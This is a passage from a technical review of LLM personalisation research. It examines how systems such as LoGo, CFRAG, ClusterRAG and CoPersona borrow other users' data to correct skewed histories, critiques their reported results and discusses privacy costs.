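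The paper's sample prompt for updating the global memory is meant for films, but its instructions are to find patterns between paper titles and their references, which is a different LaMP task. This may just be a copying error in the paper. If the researchers did use this prompt for films, the global memory was probably worse than it could have been.

The results for film tags and star ratings were:

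| Personal information in the prompt | Film accuracy, without global memory | Film accuracy, with global memory | Rating error, without global memory | Rating error, with global memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.457 | 0.504 | 0.304 | 0.290 |
| Retrieved item | 0.513 | 0.524 | 0.259 | 0.250 |
| User profile | 0.556 | 0.589 | 0.241 | 0.286 |
| Profile and retrieved item | 0.581 | 0.601 | 0.250 | 0.239 |

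Rating error is the mean absolute error, so lower is better. (The ratings in this version do not have the mathematical problem described above.)

Global memory improved film-tagging accuracy in every comparison, but personal information helped more. A user's profile alone gave an accuracy of 0.556, compared with 0.504 for global memory alone. Even randomly retrieved items raised accuracy to 0.513, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from seeing how people use the tags rather than from adjusting to one user's tastes.

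When the prompt contained a profile but no retrieved item, adding the global memory increased the average rating error from 0.241 to 0.286 and the root mean squared error from 0.538 to 0.567. The paper's summary is therefore wrong to say that LoGo outperforms the matching version without global memory "across all metrics". When the prompt contained both a profile and a retrieved item, adding the global memory also slightly lowered the paper-title score on ROUGE-L, which compares word sequences, from 0.432 to 0.427.

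Differences in how people use stars may explain the larger rating error. If a user gives five stars to anything they enjoy, a summary of how most reviewers rate could change a correct prediction of five to a four. The paper does not break down the errors by user, so we cannot check this. It also does not report diversity for the prompt-only version, so the claim about reducing bias has no direct support for that version.

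The gain over the best personal prompt, from 0.581 to 0.601, is fairly small. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, followed OPPU's procedure to evaluate their method on 100 film taggers with 3,302 test films. LoGo's procedure is also based on OPPU's. If the test films were the same, the gain is about 66 more films tagged correctly. Those 66 films would be better evidence that the gain is not due to chance if they were spread over 60 users than if they came from three.

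### Sharing knowledge and sharing preferences

A system can use other people's records to learn how to do the task, such as by learning what sort of film people call "dystopia". It can also use them to learn what people tend to choose, such as how often they tag a film "dystopia". In Bayes' rule, the first improves the likelihood and the second improves the prior. Only the second directly corrects for a skewed history, and LoGo's results do not separate the two effects.

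Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, did make a similar separation in ShareMem, a memory system for AI agents that carry out tasks such as using websites, ordering food or writing code. ShareMem lets agents for different users share procedures, while each user's preferences stay in a private store. A shared procedure might include checking for dietary requirements, which the agent then looks up in the user's own memory.

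Sharing procedures helped most when users lacked relevant experience of their own. In one experiment, the researchers divided the same website tasks among 20 simulated users in different ways, which changed how often a user already had experience of the website in a test task. The gain from sharing is the increase in the percentage of steps the agent got right, compared with using only the user's own memory.

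| Test tasks where the user already had experience of the site | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0% | +4.10 points |
| 49.6% | +1.30 points |
| 98.8% | −0.13 points |

This is what we would expect from shrinkage, although the experience here is knowledge of websites rather than taste. *AMEM4Rec* (2026) similarly found that a memory shared between users improved recommendations for people with only two or three past interactions.

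Hu and colleagues also tested Share-All, a version that could retrieve other users' preferences. It marked these as someone else's and told the agent to treat them only as weak hints. Where possible, it filled at least seven of the ten preference slots with the user's own preferences. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on food delivery, shop and travel tasks.

| Model | Own preferences only | With own and shared procedures | With other users' preferences as well |
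|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 26.93 | 29.10 | 25.90 |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 22.78 | 25.03 | 23.99 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 17.51 | 19.67 | 18.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.88 | 23.13 | 22.96 |

Every model was less successful when given other people's preferences along with shared procedures than when given the procedures alone. On coding tasks, adding the preferences also lowered each of the four models' average scores, by 7.6 points on a 100-point scale for Gemma.

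Sometimes an agent acted on the wrong person's preference. One ordered a hot milk tea because another customer had liked it hot, although the user's own memory specified extra ice. Another booked a business-class flight for someone who should have had economy. A model judge confirmed this mistake in 235 (3.5%) of the 6,809 failed service tasks in which the agent had seen other people's preferences. The true share could be higher, because the judge had to give the same verdict three times and its first screening may have missed cases.

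Share-All differs from LoGo's global memory because it retrieves particular people's preferences, while LoGo summarises patterns across everyone. A summary is less likely to include one person's details, such as a drink order. The tasks used to test Share-All also had requirements the agent had to meet, whereas a film can reasonably have several tags. But the results show that telling a model to treat other people's preferences as hints does not guarantee that it will, which is a concern for LoGo's prompt-based mediator.

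Sui and colleagues provide more evidence that other people's records cannot easily replace a user's own. From each user's history, they calculated an adjustment to the model's internal state that made the user's past labels more likely. They removed the part that average responses to each label could explain, then tested the rest on new films and news articles. The adjustment helped when it came from the user's own history, but not reliably when it came from a random person or the person with the most similar mix of labels. A user's history therefore contains more information about them than how often each label occurs.

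LINEUP relies heavily on shared training. It has 32 small modules trained on many users. For each request, it uses the user's history and the new item to choose four modules, which it combines. It then adds a correction controlled by only eight numbers per user. On film tagging, LINEUP's accuracy was 0.645, against 0.619 for OPPU. Without the individual correction, LINEUP's accuracy was 0.634, and it fell to 0.497 when the system chose from a random subset of the shared modules for each user. Most of the useful capacity could be shared, but selecting the right parts required the user's own history.

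On news categorisation, LINEUP's F1 advantage over OPPU grew from 0.024 when each user had one past article to 0.065 with full histories. Shared training can evidently help people with long histories too. But the two systems differ in several other ways, and Sui and colleagues did not test whether the improvement came from correcting skew.

### A test that would settle the matter

Deng notes that personalisation benchmarks, including LaMP, measure aggregate accuracy. An average cannot show whether global memory corrects skewed histories or just makes a system better at the task. A more decisive test would take the same people and deliberately skew their histories.

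Suppose a user has tagged 300 films, half of them sci-fi. The researchers set aside 100 at random as test films, which leaves about 100 sci-fi films and 100 others. From these they make two histories of 50 films. One is representative, with 25 sci-fi films and 25 others, and the other is skewed, with 40 sci-fi films and 10 others. The user, test films and history length are the same, so any difference in the predictions comes from which films are in the history. Repeating this with histories of 10 and 100 films would separate the effect of skew from the effect of length. LoGo's comparison of active and inactive users could not separate them.

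Each history would be tested with and without the global memory. If E is the prediction error, the effect on skew is

(E without global − E with global, skewed history) − (E without global − E with global, representative history)

A positive result means global memory helps more when the history is skewed. If global memory only teaches the model to tag films better, the two gains should be about the same and the result should be close to zero.

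The error should be measured in several ways. One is the distance between the predicted and true shares of each tag, calculated separately for every user:

distance = ½ Σ |predicted share − true share|

If the true shares are 50% sci-fi, 25% comedy and 25% drama, and the system predicts 80%, 10% and 10%, the distance is 0.30. Unlike entropy, this measure gets worse if the system spreads its predictions over tags the user would not choose. It doesn't show whether each film has the right tag, so the researchers would also need accuracy and the probability the model gave to the user's real choice.

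The researchers should measure errors on rare tags separately, because skew does most harm to interests missing from the history. For each user, they could measure how many of the test films with tags under-represented in the skewed history the system identifies. They should also count how often it assigns those tags wrongly.

This requires many test films. If a tag applies to 5% of films, a test of 3,302 films contains about 165 with that tag. If the system finds half of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and wider if results vary a lot between users. Sui and colleagues repeated their main tests three times and, in their analyses of users' modules and histories, calculated uncertainty by resampling users. Resampling is important here because repeated training runs do not show whether a result depends on a few people.

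The test should also compare different kinds of global memory, built without the test users' records. One could contain only how often the community uses each tag, and another only what sort of films people give each tag. If the first corrects the skew, the improvement comes from better information about typical choices. If only the second improves the results, better knowledge of the task explains the gain. A third memory with the tags shuffled between films would show whether extra text or training helps regardless of its content. The test should also include simple shrinkage and class-balanced prompts, since a complicated mediator is worthwhile only if it outperforms them.

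The test users should include people whose real histories are lopsided but accurately reflect their tastes, such as devoted sci-fi fans. The global memory should change their predictions very little. If it makes predictions more varied for these users as well as everyone else, it is pulling people towards the average whether or not their histories misrepresent them.

*From Personal to Collective* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the LoGo paper, has public code, so other researchers could adapt the system for this test. The test would measure how well global memory corrects skew that researchers add, but not skew already in the user's record, because the test films come from that record too. Measuring the original skew would require showing people films at random, as in the streaming example.

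## Tests of which other users to borrow from

LoGo summarises the whole population or a large community. Other systems select a few people for each user and put those people's records into the prompt. This can leave out unhelpful records, but the system has to identify similar people, and a skewed history can distort the selection.

### Finding similar users and choosing their records

*Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called CFRAG. It finds similar users with a small neural network that turns each user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Because no dataset labels which users are alike, the researchers train the network on two altered copies of every history, made for example by keeping one continuous stretch, hiding some records or shuffling them.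 The network learns to give copies of the same history similar embeddings and different people's histories dissimilar ones. CFRAG then selects the m users whose embeddings are closest to the current user's. These include the current user, so m = 4 means three other people.

Next, a retrieval program takes the five highest-scoring records from each of these histories:

score = (1 − α) × similarity(request, record) + α × similarity(user, record)

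Because of the second term, the same request can bring up different records for different users. A second program, the reranker, then reads each record alongside the request, takes the user's embedding into account, and keeps the best five overall for the prompt.

To train both programs, the researchers have the language model answer each request once for every candidate record, then compare its answers with what the user actually wrote or chose. The programs learn to prefer the records that led to good answers, while the language model stays unchanged.

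These are the film-tagging results with Llama-3-8B. ROPG is an earlier method that also trains its search on the model's answers, but uses only the user's own history.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No history | 0.299 |
| Own history, ordinary search by meaning | 0.457 |
| Own history, ROPG | 0.468 |
| CFRAG | 0.534 |
| CFRAG without other users | 0.494 |
| CFRAG without training the reranker | 0.470 |

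Other users' records account for 0.040 of CFRAG's 0.066 advantage over ROPG, and better selection from the user's own history accounts for the rest. Without reranker training, CFRAG still had other users' records but did no better than ROPG, so those records helped only when the system selected them well. CFRAG's advantage was much smaller with a second model, Qwen2-7B, where it scored 0.396 and ROPG scored 0.383.

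CFRAG's F1 scores do not show whether it got better at rare tags. Its reported F1 for film tagging is 0.036, which is its accuracy divided by 15, the number of tags. The other systems' scores follow the same pattern, and F1 is always half the accuracy on the citation task, which has two possible answers. This would happen if the researchers calculated F1 for one film at a time, since a correct answer would score 1 for its own tag and 0 for the other 14, an average of 1/15.

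Shi and colleagues also tested which users to borrow from, but only on citations and paper titles. The most similar users gave the best results, the next most similar did worse, and randomly chosen users did worst. Part of this gap may arise because the most similar group includes the current user, while the other two groups may have left out that person's own records. Accuracy on citations was highest with four users, while paper titles kept improving as the number grew.

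### Whether neighbours supply taste or knowledge

An example from the CFRAG paper suggests that other people's records can help without revealing anything about taste. The model had to write a headline for an article that referred to people only as "she" and "his". The user's own articles suggested that "she" was Hillary Clinton, and similar users' articles suggested that "his" referred to Donald Trump. This background knowledge could help any user.

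Nkhata, Oyshi and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *ClusterRAG*, testing similar users' records with and without the user's own. Their system averages the embeddings of each person's records, groups people whose averages are close, and ranks the members of each group by similarity. By default, it borrows from one similar user and puts two records in the prompt. They used FlanT5-base, which they had trained on the tasks.

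| Records available | Film accuracy | Film F1 | Star-rating error | Tweets (ROUGE-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.520 | 0.440 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| The user's own | 0.649 | 0.612 | 0.271 | 0.514 |
| A similar user's | 0.644 | 0.607 | 0.284 | 0.507 |
| Both | 0.661 | 0.620 | 0.270 | 0.521 |
| The user's own and a random user's | Not tested | Not tested | 0.320 | 0.458 |

A similar user's records were almost as useful as the user's own. We would expect a larger gap if the records mainly conveyed personal taste. The model may instead have learned from them how people use the tags. The similar user may also have tagged the same film, in which case the prompt would contain another person's answer to the same question. Nkhata and colleagues do not report how often the users' films overlapped in this way.

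This is compatible with Sui and colleagues' finding that other people's records could not reliably replace a user's own. They first removed the effect of average responses to each label, so their test was closer to a test of individual taste.

Other users' examples reduced the average error in predicted star ratings in both systems, but by much more in CFRAG. Removing them from CFRAG raised the error from 0.281 to 0.344, while adding a similar user's examples to ClusterRAG reduced it only from 0.271 to 0.270. CFRAG's language model had no training on the task, so it could learn from anyone's examples how reviews correspond to stars. ClusterRAG's model had already learned this from many users in training, so another user's examples could add less.

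Adding a similar user also mattered less than other design choices. It raised ClusterRAG's film-tagging accuracy by 0.012, while accuracy ranged from 0.609 to 0.661 depending on the search method. Accuracy peaked at 0.668 with three similar users and fell to 0.658 with five. All the results come from single runs.

ClusterRAG scored 0.661 and CFRAG 0.534, but this does not show that ClusterRAG chooses neighbours better. The CFRAG score matches the one Shi and colleagues reported for an untrained Llama-3, while ClusterRAG's trained model reached 0.520 without any history. Even the same model, Qwen2-7B without any history, had a film-tagging accuracy of 0.291 in one paper and 0.521 in the other.

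A system can also borrow trained parts of a model instead of records. In PER-PCS, Tan, Liu and Jiang (2024) split existing users' trained modules into pieces and assemble the pieces into a module for a new user. HYDRA, by Zhuang and colleagues (2024), is for language models whose weights developers cannot change. It trains small helper models with a shared base and a separate part for each user.

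An analysis by Sui and colleagues may explain why this is feasible. They looked for common directions in the changes that users' modules make to a model. They found that 32 directions, 0.8% of the possible number, captured 54% to 68% of the changes made by other users' modules, measured by squared size, while 32 random directions captured 0.78%.

### Using other people to find what is distinctive

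Other people's records can also help a system work out how a user differs from them. DPL, introduced by Qiu, Zhao and colleagues in 2025, compares a user with representative other users and writes a summary of the differences, such as a harsher tone or an interest in different topics. It adds this summary to the prompt. DEP, introduced in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (Qiu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), represents the differences as numbers instead. It compares the user's responses with other people's responses to similar content, then feeds the result into a language model whose weights stay fixed.

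These methods use other people's data to estimate δᵣ in θᵣ = θ₀ + δᵣ, which is how the user differs from what everyone shares (θ₀). Shrinkage pulls δᵣ towards zero.

Comparing responses to the same items could also help with a skewed history. Suppose a user has tagged eight of ten films "sci-fi" because a streaming service's home page was full of science fiction. If other people gave the same tag to seven of those ten films, this user is only slightly more inclined to use it. The comparison removes much of the effect of which films are in the history. It does not show what the user would have watched with a different home page, and emphasising differences between users might exaggerate them.

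### Borrowing one facet at a time

Two people can have similar taste in films and very different writing styles. A single similarity score hides this difference, and it can also make people look alike only because their histories cover the same subjects. *CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares users separately on several facets. For book reviews, these include genre preference, critical tone and review length.

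To find its facets, CoPersona groups users by their reviews and uses a language model to identify the characteristics that best distinguish the groups. A model then summarises each user on every facet from up to six reviews and rates the evidence as none, weak, moderate or strong. CoPersona links each user to up to five others on each facet, giving less weight to links with little evidence.

It uses these links in two ways. It adds similar users' summaries to the prompt, with up to two short quotations from each person's reviews. It also calculates a numerical version of each facet, which is essentially

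γ × user's own facet + (1 − γ) × average of similar users' facets

and feeds the results into the model. The weight γ rises with the strength of the evidence, so the system relies on other people mainly where a user's own record is thin. If a user has said nothing about genre, it can find similar people through other facets and borrow their genre preferences.

This resembles shrinkage, except that γ depends on a model's rating of the evidence instead of the number of records. It has a similar weakness, because someone with dozens of sci-fi reviews would probably get a "strong" rating for genre even if the home page had determined what they watched.

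Zhang and colleagues tested CoPersona on writing Amazon reviews from the product, star rating and review title. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores against the user's actual review.

| Products | Own records retrieved | DPL | DEP | CoPersona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.3149 | 0.3194 | 0.3621 | 0.3953 |
| Films and TV | 0.2693 | 0.2845 | 0.3061 | 0.3142 |
| CDs and vinyl | 0.2796 | 0.2952 | 0.3143 | 0.3216 |
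| Video games | 0.2553 | 0.2626 | 0.2655 | 0.2928 |
| Musical instruments | 0.2449 | 0.2401 | 0.2319 | 0.2447 |
| Sports and outdoors | 0.2826 | 0.2775 | 0.2839 | 0.3004 |

CoPersona had the highest score in five categories, but simple retrieval narrowly beat it on musical instruments. On METEOR, a measure that also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word, CoPersona scored 0.176 on instruments, the lowest of the six methods tested, and came behind three methods on sports equipment. DPL scored below simple retrieval on instruments and sports, two of the three categories the researchers chose for their shorter histories.

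The comparison between CoPersona and DEP does not isolate the benefit of borrowing, because Zhang and colleagues trained CoPersona's language model further while DEP's stayed fixed. On books, ROUGE-1 fell to 0.3822 without the similar users' text and to 0.3673 without the numerical facets. They did not report a score for the trained model with both removed. Choosing the user's most recent reviews instead of the most relevant ones raised the score to 0.4062, nearly as large a gain as adding similar users' text.

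The test also does not show that CoPersona corrects skewed histories. Between 88% and 100% of users, depending on the product category, had at least one facet without strong evidence. Zhang and colleagues do not compare results for well-covered and poorly covered facets, so the gains could have come from either. Writing a review whose star rating is already known is very different from choosing a tag, and word overlap does not measure whether a system overuses one label.

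### Users with short and long histories

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested classification in *Persona-DB*, using GPT-3.5 to predict whether a Twitter user's response to a news headline would be positive, negative or neutral. The model first extracts facts and opinions from a person's posts, then infers broader traits from these, such as a concern for social justice. Persona-DB matches people on categories such as values, ideology and profession. For each prediction, it retrieves up to 40 items, a quarter of them from similar users.

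The table gives accuracy and average F1 in percent. Unlike the F1 scores for CFRAG, these do reflect the balance between labels.

| Users | Accuracy without others | Accuracy with others | F1 without others | F1 with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 61.79 | 62.66 | 50.39 | 50.59 |
| 100 with the shortest histories | 73.79 | 77.67 | 49.79 | 57.29 |
| 300 with the longest histories | 63.50 | 65.58 | 49.67 | 52.72 |

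Very few predictions account for the seemingly large gains for short histories. The percentages are consistent with tests of 1,039 responses overall, including 103 from people with the shortest histories and 337 from those with the longest. If those sizes are right, borrowing led to four more correct predictions for people with the shortest histories, seven more for those with the longest and two fewer for the 599 responses in between, a net gain of nine. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

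Predictions of how strongly people would react improved more consistently. The correlation between predicted and actual strength rose from 0.450 to 0.479 across all users, from 0.533 to 0.568 for users with the shortest histories and from 0.444 to 0.497 for those with the longest. Borrowing from other users may have helped people with long histories too, though Sun and colleagues did not measure whether those histories were skewed.

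The best share of items to borrow from other users depended on how many items the system retrieved. Borrowing a larger share improved the results when the system retrieved many items, but when it retrieved only a few, borrowing too many sometimes made predictions worse, probably because the borrowed items displaced the most relevant ones from the user's own history.

### Similar users may have the same skew

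Suppose two people have each tagged ten films, eight of them "sci-fi". One is a fan who would choose sci-fi 80% of the time. The other would choose it half the time, but sees mostly sci-fi on their home page. The system adds ten films borrowed from other users to each person's history. Of the borrowed films, 75% are sci-fi if they come from people with similar histories, and 30% if they come from the whole community. The table shows the error in the estimated sci-fi share, in percentage points, when the system gives all 20 films equal weight.

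| Source of the estimate | Real fan | Person with a skewed history |
|---|---|---|
| Own films only | 0 | 30 |
| Own films and similar users' films | 2.5 | 27.5 |
| Own films and the community's films | 25 | 5 |

Similar users are the better source for the fan and the community for the other person. Their histories are identical, so a system given only tags has no basis for choosing between the two sources.

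CFRAG and ClusterRAG did better in tests when they borrowed from similar users rather than random ones. These tests don't settle which users to borrow from, because both systems had to predict choices recorded in the users' own histories. If a website's recommendations had influenced those choices, borrowing from people with the same skew would raise the score. CFRAG's training adds to the problem because it rewards records that help the model reproduce what the user did.

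Random users also represent the community poorly. A few records from one random person mostly reflect that person's habits, and this noise hurt ClusterRAG's results. Averaging over thousands of people greatly reduces this noise, although it favours popular choices.

Matching people on something other than the skewed part of their history could help. If someone's tone or preferred review length is related to the genres they like, CoPersona could find similar people without using the genre record. Persona-DB's categories could have the opposite effect on political subjects. If a system predicts a person's view of a news story from people with the same ideology, it is likely to assume that the person agrees with their own side.

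### Who loses from borrowing

An average gain can include losses for some users. ClusterRAG's accuracy gain of 0.012 on film tagging is a net gain of fewer than 20 films. Borrowing from other users could, for example, have corrected 60 predictions and made about 40 correct ones wrong. The significance test that Nkhata and colleagues used depends on the actual counts of both kinds of change, but they report only the test's result.

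The main results for the four systems are broken down by task, product category or history length, but not by how unusual a user's tastes are. They therefore cannot show whether borrowing from other users' examples harms people like the sci-fi fan, or the niche users whom popularity bias affects most.

ClusterRAG puts everyone its grouping method leaves out into one extra group, then looks for each person's most similar user within that group. This gives some reason for concern, because these people may have nothing in common except that they are unlike everyone else.

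*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) provides some evidence about unusual users. In its test, a simulated student asks a tutor 24 questions and, for each one, chooses between two answers in different teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof and a worked example. The paper's method, CODuel, learns from earlier students which types of preferences are common. It uses that mix of types as its initial estimate for each new student and updates the estimate after every choice.

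Puech and colleagues scored CODuel on a scale where choosing styles at random gets 0 and always choosing the best pair gets 100. It scored between 44 and 48 on three groups of new students. The students in one group each had two quirks, such as disliking numbered lists, and the method worked about as well for them as for the others. Starting from several types and learning quickly from each choice may therefore protect people with unusual preferences. But the scores are averages over simulated students, whose quirks concerned only the style of the answers.

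### Whether to learn individual or shared preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects to a different use of other people's data. Developers usually train a language model on many people's choices between pairs of answers, combined into a single score. She argues that this produces a model for an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everyone. Someone with minority preferences on length, formality and level of detail gets an answer that doesn't suit them on any of the three.

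Gârbacea also argues that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral. She cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. She acknowledges that the theorem does not apply directly to training a language model and uses it only as motivation. More practically, she argues that developers treat disagreement as noise when it often reflects real differences between people.

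She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. This claim is too strong when a system knows little about a user. If someone would choose sci-fi 40% of the time, ten of their own films give a less accurate estimate of that rate than the same films combined with community data. She also cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, but in tests by Salemi and colleagues, adding a user's history made two models slightly worse at paraphrasing tweets.

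Gârbacea thinks filter bubbles could narrow what people see more with an assistant than with a recommender, because an assistant analyses and summarises information as well as selecting it. If everyone gets different information, people may also lose the common ground they need for public debate.

She answers that shared preferences can also reduce variety, citing Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), who found that extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. She adds that developers can limit personalisation. Under such limits, an assistant would adapt its style and tone freely, apply safeguards on subjects that involve people's values, and keep facts the same for everyone. It would satisfy a person's preferences as far as possible while still showing them a minimum variety of views. Users could inspect, correct and delete what it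 had learned, and it could also respect a person's wish not to be in a filter bubble.

It is hard to decide how much variety is enough, and of what kind. A system could meet a minimum for variety by adding options that nobody wants. It needs some reference for what a person might reasonably want to see, which a skewed history cannot provide. Other people's choices are an obvious source, so this safeguard may depend on shared data.

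Critics also argue that regulators cannot easily audit a system that behaves differently for every user, and that a detailed model of someone's psychology makes manipulation easier. Gârbacea replies that core standards can stay the same for everyone, which is reasonable for facts and safety. She also replies that imposing majority preferences is a form of manipulation too, but this does not make personalised manipulation less dangerous. Her paper argues a position without experiments, so it does not show that the proposed limits would work.

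Another objection is that people's preferences change with mood and context. Gârbacea responds that systems should distinguish stable preferences from temporary ones. This would help with some skewed histories, for example by keeping a system from treating a single request for a thriller as a lasting taste.

Her argument is compatible with borrowing from other users, because it concerns whose preferences a system should serve, while CFRAG and shrinkage concern the evidence used to estimate those preferences. Several techniques she recommends, such as placing people with similar preferences near each other in a shared space, already learn from many users. A system can use other people's data to serve one person, as long as its estimate moves towards that person's preferences when good evidence about them is available.

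### The privacy cost

The systems differ in how much of other people's data they give the model. CFRAG and ClusterRAG use whole records, while CoPersona uses summaries and short quotations. Persona-DB can include traits that a model inferred, which the person may never have stated and may not even know about.

Film tags are fairly harmless, but an assistant's memory can include health problems, money worries and family conflicts. If an assistant worked like CFRAG, one person's conversation could appear in a stranger's prompt, and the model might repeat it. The model could also reveal something just by acting on it. In Hu and colleagues' test, the ordering agent chose a hot milk tea because another customer liked it hot, which disclosed a little about that customer. The person whose records the system borrows also doesn't benefit from the answer.

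Shi and colleagues chose not to train their language model partly because training might make it memorise users' information, but CFRAG still puts other users' records in the prompt. Nkhata and colleagues point out that ClusterRAG compares users by their embeddings instead of their raw text. This protects users' privacy during the comparison, but the prompt still contains the text of the selected records.

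They recommend anonymisation and tighter control over the data, as do Sun and colleagues, who also call for users' consent. Bi and colleagues cite research showing that indirect clues in ordinary text can reveal sensitive characteristics, so removing names is not enough by itself.

People with unusual tastes may also face a higher privacy risk. Bi and colleagues describe attacks that try to detect whether a person's data was used to train a system that generates artificial records. The attacks worked best where the system had copied its training data too closely, which happened more often for under-represented groups. A prompt that contains real records raises a similar concern, because a rare combination of interests is easier to recognise. But hiding people with rare tastes removes information that could help others who share them.

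How much the system exposes about other users depends on what it needs to borrow from them. To correct a skewed prior by shrinkage, it needs only the share of each tag across a large group, which reveals very little about any one member. Retrieving whole records exposes much more. Most of what those records add may be knowledge of the task, which a model can also learn from public examples or from people who have agreed to share their data.
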